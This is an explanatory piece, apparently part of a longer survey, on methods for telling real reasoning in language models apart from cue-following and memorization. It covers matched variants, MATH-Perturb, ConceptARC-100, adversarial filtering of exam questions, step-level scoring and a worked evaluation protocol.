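A *matched variant* tests the same skill as the original item, at the same difficulty, but removes or reverses a suspected cue. A *contrast set* is a group of matched variants made through small changes that usually alter the right answer.

It is hard to reverse a cue while keeping the difficulty the same. If a problem asks how many pears Ana had at first, given that she gave away 6 and has 14 left, the word "left" suggests subtraction but the answer requires addition. The solver also has to reason backwards, so a model that fails may have relied on "left" or may find backward reasoning difficult. A better test is "Ana has 14 pears in the left basket and 6 in the right one. How many does she have?", because "left" still suggests subtraction but no backward reasoning is needed.

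*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) gives sensible rules for writing variants of logic puzzles. The change should be small, the new puzzle should be about as difficult and rely on the same principle, and its answer should be unique and different from the old one. Because the answer changes, the evaluator can easily spot a model that recites the old one.

In Balepur and colleagues' question about heat-releasing reactions, the correct answer, a car engine, was the only option that didn't belong in a kitchen. To confirm that this was the cue, they replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also correct. Given only the options again, Gemini chose the glass bottle.

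In GSM-Symbolic, the best-known set of math problem variants, Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They tested 25 models, found that accuracy consistently fell on the new versions, and took this as a sign of limits in the models' logical reasoning.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test with 20 of these models. Only eight showed a statistically significant change once the analysis allowed for some of the 100 problems being harder than others. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, so a model that reasons perfectly but makes arithmetic mistakes would do worse on them. Długosz and colleagues report that the larger numbers account for half of the remaining cases. For five of the eight models, the change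 was not significant with any of four other prompt formats.

These results undermine the general claim about reasoning, but they don't show that the other 12 models were unaffected. A score of 80% on 100 original problems has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so the analysis could easily miss a small drop.

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains two variants of each of 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH. The original method still solves the simple variant. The hard variant looks almost the same as the original problem but requires a more difficult method.

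| | Original | Simple variant | Hard variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94% | 95% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92% | 91% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 62% | 39% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21% | 8% | 6% |

All 18 models did worse on the hard variants than on the originals. This drop alone doesn't show that the models relied on cues or memory, because any solver will do worse on harder problems. If the evaluator of the invented suite rewrote the easy items and accidentally made them as hard as the medium ones, the skilled model's score would fall from 85% to 55%, and the model would seem to have relied on a cue.

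Huang and colleagues therefore read individual errors. In one original problem, three people are chosen from a round table of ten, and the probability that they were sitting next to each other is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three are chosen in order, and the first must have been sitting next to the second and the second next to the third, which lowers the probability to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12. Huang and colleagues attribute about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude's to memorized methods or answers. These estimates come from only 20 errors, but wrong answers that match the original problem are much better evidence of memorization than the drop in score.

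On the simple variants, MetaMath-13B's score fell from 32% to 7% for problems from MATH's training set but rose from 5% to 8% for problems from the test set. If rewriting had made the problems harder, both scores should have fallen, so the model had probably memorized many of the training problems.

Variants seem to affect current models less. Gull and colleagues reworded 275 of their engineering problems without changing the numbers, and none of the eleven models they tested scored significantly differently. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) adds distracting context to the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic, and GPT-4o mini was the only model tested whose performance collapsed.

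*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies 13 kinds of change to math problems. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Open models lost much more, and some fell to 0% on problems with distorted syntax or text encoded as a visual pattern. Those versions may be hard to read, so they aren't matched variants. All the models did relatively well when the researchers substituted words and kept the format.

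### Several test inputs for one rule

A wrong rule can give the right answer once or twice by accident, but it is less likely to do so ten times. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built a program that generates ConceptARC-style puzzles with as many grids as needed for each. They used it to create ConceptARC-100, which has 100 new tasks for each of the 16 concepts. In each task, the model gets three examples of a rule and must apply it to ten test grids.

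The best open model that Mondorf and colleagues tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the grids, but it solved all ten grids in only 23.2% of the tasks. They conclude that models struggle to apply rules consistently. However, independent errors would also make the all-ten score lower than the per-grid score. If the model had an independent 63.5% chance of solving each grid, it would solve all ten in $0.635^{10}$, or 1.1%, of the tasks.

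| | Qwen3.5-27B | Independent 63.5% chance on every grid | Right rule for 70% of tasks, 90% of those grids correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grids solved | 63.5% | 63.5% | 63% |
| Tasks with all ten grids solved | 23.2% | 1.1% | 24% |
| Tasks with at least one grid solved | 93.2% | almost 100% | 70% |

The model scored far above 1.1%, so its correct answers must be concentrated in certain tasks. The last column describes a hypothetical model that finds the right rule for 70% of the tasks, makes a mistake on one grid in ten when applying it, and fails all the other tasks. This model would get almost the same two scores as Qwen3.5-27B. So the stricter score alone doesn't rule out a model that finds the right rule for most tasks but occasionally misapplies it.

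This explanation doesn't fit the share of tasks with at least one correct grid, which was 93% for Qwen3.5-27B and would be 70% for the careless model. In many tasks, Qwen3.5-27B may have had a rule that worked on only some grids. Running the same ten grids several times would help confirm this, because random slips should fall on different grids each time, while a partial rule should fail on the same ones.

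Gull and colleagues' benchmark, which has 15 versions of each problem template, shows a similar pattern. gpt-oss-20b scored 81% overall and solved all 15 versions for 31% of the templates. If its errors had been independent, it would have solved all 15 for only about 4%.

To check that the failures weren't due to impossible grids, Mondorf and colleagues reviewed every task by hand. For 69% of the tasks, at least one model solved each of the ten grids. The reasoning models averaged 54% on the original ConceptARC and 31% on the new version. The models may have seen the original puzzles in training, but the new tasks may also be harder, particularly those about counting, so the difference doesn't measure memorization.

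The same study found evidence that models do form stable abstractions. The researchers recorded Qwen3.5-27B's internal activity after it had read the examples for each task. They then compared the activity for one task with the activity for two others, one that used the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, and one that used a different operation. In the layer with the clearest pattern, the activity was more similar for the task with the same operation 73.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was still 71.6% when they compared only tasks with similar-looking grids. It was 64.5% when the matching task shared one of ConceptARC's concepts, such as "inside and outside", rather than an operation.

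The model seems to group tasks by what has to be done to the objects, even when the rules and scenes differ. Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation, and they haven't shown that the model uses these groupings to solve the tasks. They suggest shifting the model's internal activity towards one group and checking whether the model then performs that group's operation.

### Filtering out items with cues

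An evaluator can delete items with cues instead of rewriting them. In *adversarial filtering*, a model tries to answer every item from the cues alone, and the evaluator removes the items the model answers correctly.

Ovcharov did this with the exam for judges. He gave Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options for each of the 11,990 questions, in eight random orders, and removed the questions that it answered correctly at least five times. Guessing would get five or more right on only 2.7% of questions, so the filter removes few questions without surface cues. The table shows the options-only scores on the 8,128 questions that remained.

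| Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32% | 35% | 49% | 52% |

The filter had removed the questions that Haiku could answer without seeing them, but it left in others that GPT-5.6 could answer the same way. Most of the other models scored about what they would have scored from their habit of favoring certain positions alone.

GPT-5.6 may have used legal knowledge rather than a shallow cue. Many options are complete legal statements, and the wrong ones misstate the law. In a question about what children under 14 may do by themselves, the right option is "minor everyday transactions" and a wrong one is "various everyday transactions". A model that has learned the civil code will match the first phrase to it. This counts as a shortcut if the exam should test the ability to apply the code to a question rather than knowledge of the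 code.

Filtering also favours some models over others. It keeps the questions on which Haiku tends to choose a wrong option, which is why Haiku scored below 25%. Scores also fell more for models that tended to choose the same options as Haiku, although the relationship was moderate. Ovcharov also tried rewriting the wrong options, which lowered the options-only score to 17%. That creates a new cue, because a solver could score higher by avoiding the option that looks best.

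Filtering can increase the share of items with wrong answer keys. If a model recognises the correct option but the key is wrong, the filter records a failure and keeps the item. If 5% of the items in a suite have wrong keys, and the filter removes none of these but 80% of the others, items with wrong keys make up 21% of what is left.

Filtering also removes more items from some levels of a graded suite than from others. If the invented suite had 100 items per level, a perfect filter would leave 20 easy items, 60 medium ones and 95 hard ones. The evaluator would have to write new easy items and check those for cues too.

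### Scoring the steps

An evaluator can also grade how the model reached its answer. Gull and colleagues' program checks which of an engineering problem's intermediate quantities appear in a response and recalculates any arithmetic the model wrote out.

Checking the intermediate work reveals differences between models that their final answers don't show. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash both got about 99% of the final answers right, but the program flagged faulty arithmetic in 14% of Claude's correct answers and 0.6% of DeepSeek's, though Claude also wrote out more calculations. Across all the models, an expert confirmed about 90% of the flags they checked. Wrong answers from the four lowest-scoring models still included about half of the correct intermediate quantities.

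The checks miss most conceptual mistakes, the errors that matter to an evaluator looking for shortcuts. Gull and colleagues prepared 60 solutions that misstated a rule but ended in the correct answer. The automatic checks caught none, and language models acting as judges caught at most about a third. Counting intermediate quantities also penalises a solver who uses a different but valid method.

When a task has no intermediate quantities, the evaluator has to ask the model for its rule, as Beger and colleagues did, but the model may state one rule and use another. Balepur and colleagues tested for this by planting obvious cues, such as duplicate options, and found that the models' written reasoning revealed them. A model may still be unable to report subtler cues. An evaluator could also give the stated rule to a fresh copy of the model and have it solve new grids. If its answers often differ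 from the first copy's, the first copy probably didn't use the rule it stated.

### A protocol for three levels

Suppose a suite has 200 four-option items at each level, and a model scores 85%, 55% and 29%. An evaluator could combine the checks as follows:

1. Review the answer keys, starting with items that several strong models fail, and put the right option in each position in turn to measure the model's position habit.
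2. Withhold the question, and in a separate run shuffle its words. Do both at every level. Read the items that the model still gets right and look for a cue that they share.
3. Write two variants of every item. The *control variant* changes names, numbers and wording but keeps the suspected cue. The other variant makes the same changes and also removes the cue. Have people solve a sample of both to confirm that they are equally hard.
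4. Run the originals and both variants several times.

The control variant shows how much of a drop in score comes from the rewriting itself. The scores below are for the easy, medium and hard levels, in that order.

| Control variant | Cue removed | Most likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 85%, 55%, 29% | 85%, 55%, 29% | The model has part of the skill and doesn't need this cue. |
| 85%, 55%, 29% | 25%, 25%, 25% | The model relied on the cue and has no measurable skill. |
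| 85%, 55%, 29% | 85%, 25%, 25% | The model can solve easy items but needed the cue for medium ones. |
| 85%, 55%, 29% | 55%, 40%, 27% | About half of the apparent skill depended on the cue. |
| 50%, 35%, 26% | 50%, 35%, 26% | The model memorized some originals, or the rewriting made the items harder. |

The evaluator can decide between the two explanations in the last row by giving the originals and the control variants to people who haven't seen either. If people also do worse on the variants, the rewriting made the items harder; otherwise, memory is the more likely cause.

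With 200 items per level, the difference between two scores near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points, so a drop of less than 10 points is weak evidence of a real difference. At the hard level, this suite can't distinguish the first three rows. Asking for open answers at that level would help by removing lucky guesses. A model with the skill would still solve about 10 of the 200 items, and a model without it almost none. However, open questions can be harder than multiple-choice ones, and removing the options also removes the repeated word that serves as a cue. The evaluator should therefore also try the open format on easy items that the model can solve without the cue.

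If the model keeps its score on the easy items without the cue but fails the medium items, the evaluator can give it scaffolded variants of the medium items, as STaD does, to find the step it can't do. Supplying solved steps would reveal little about a model that only followed the cue, because it wasn't working through the steps.
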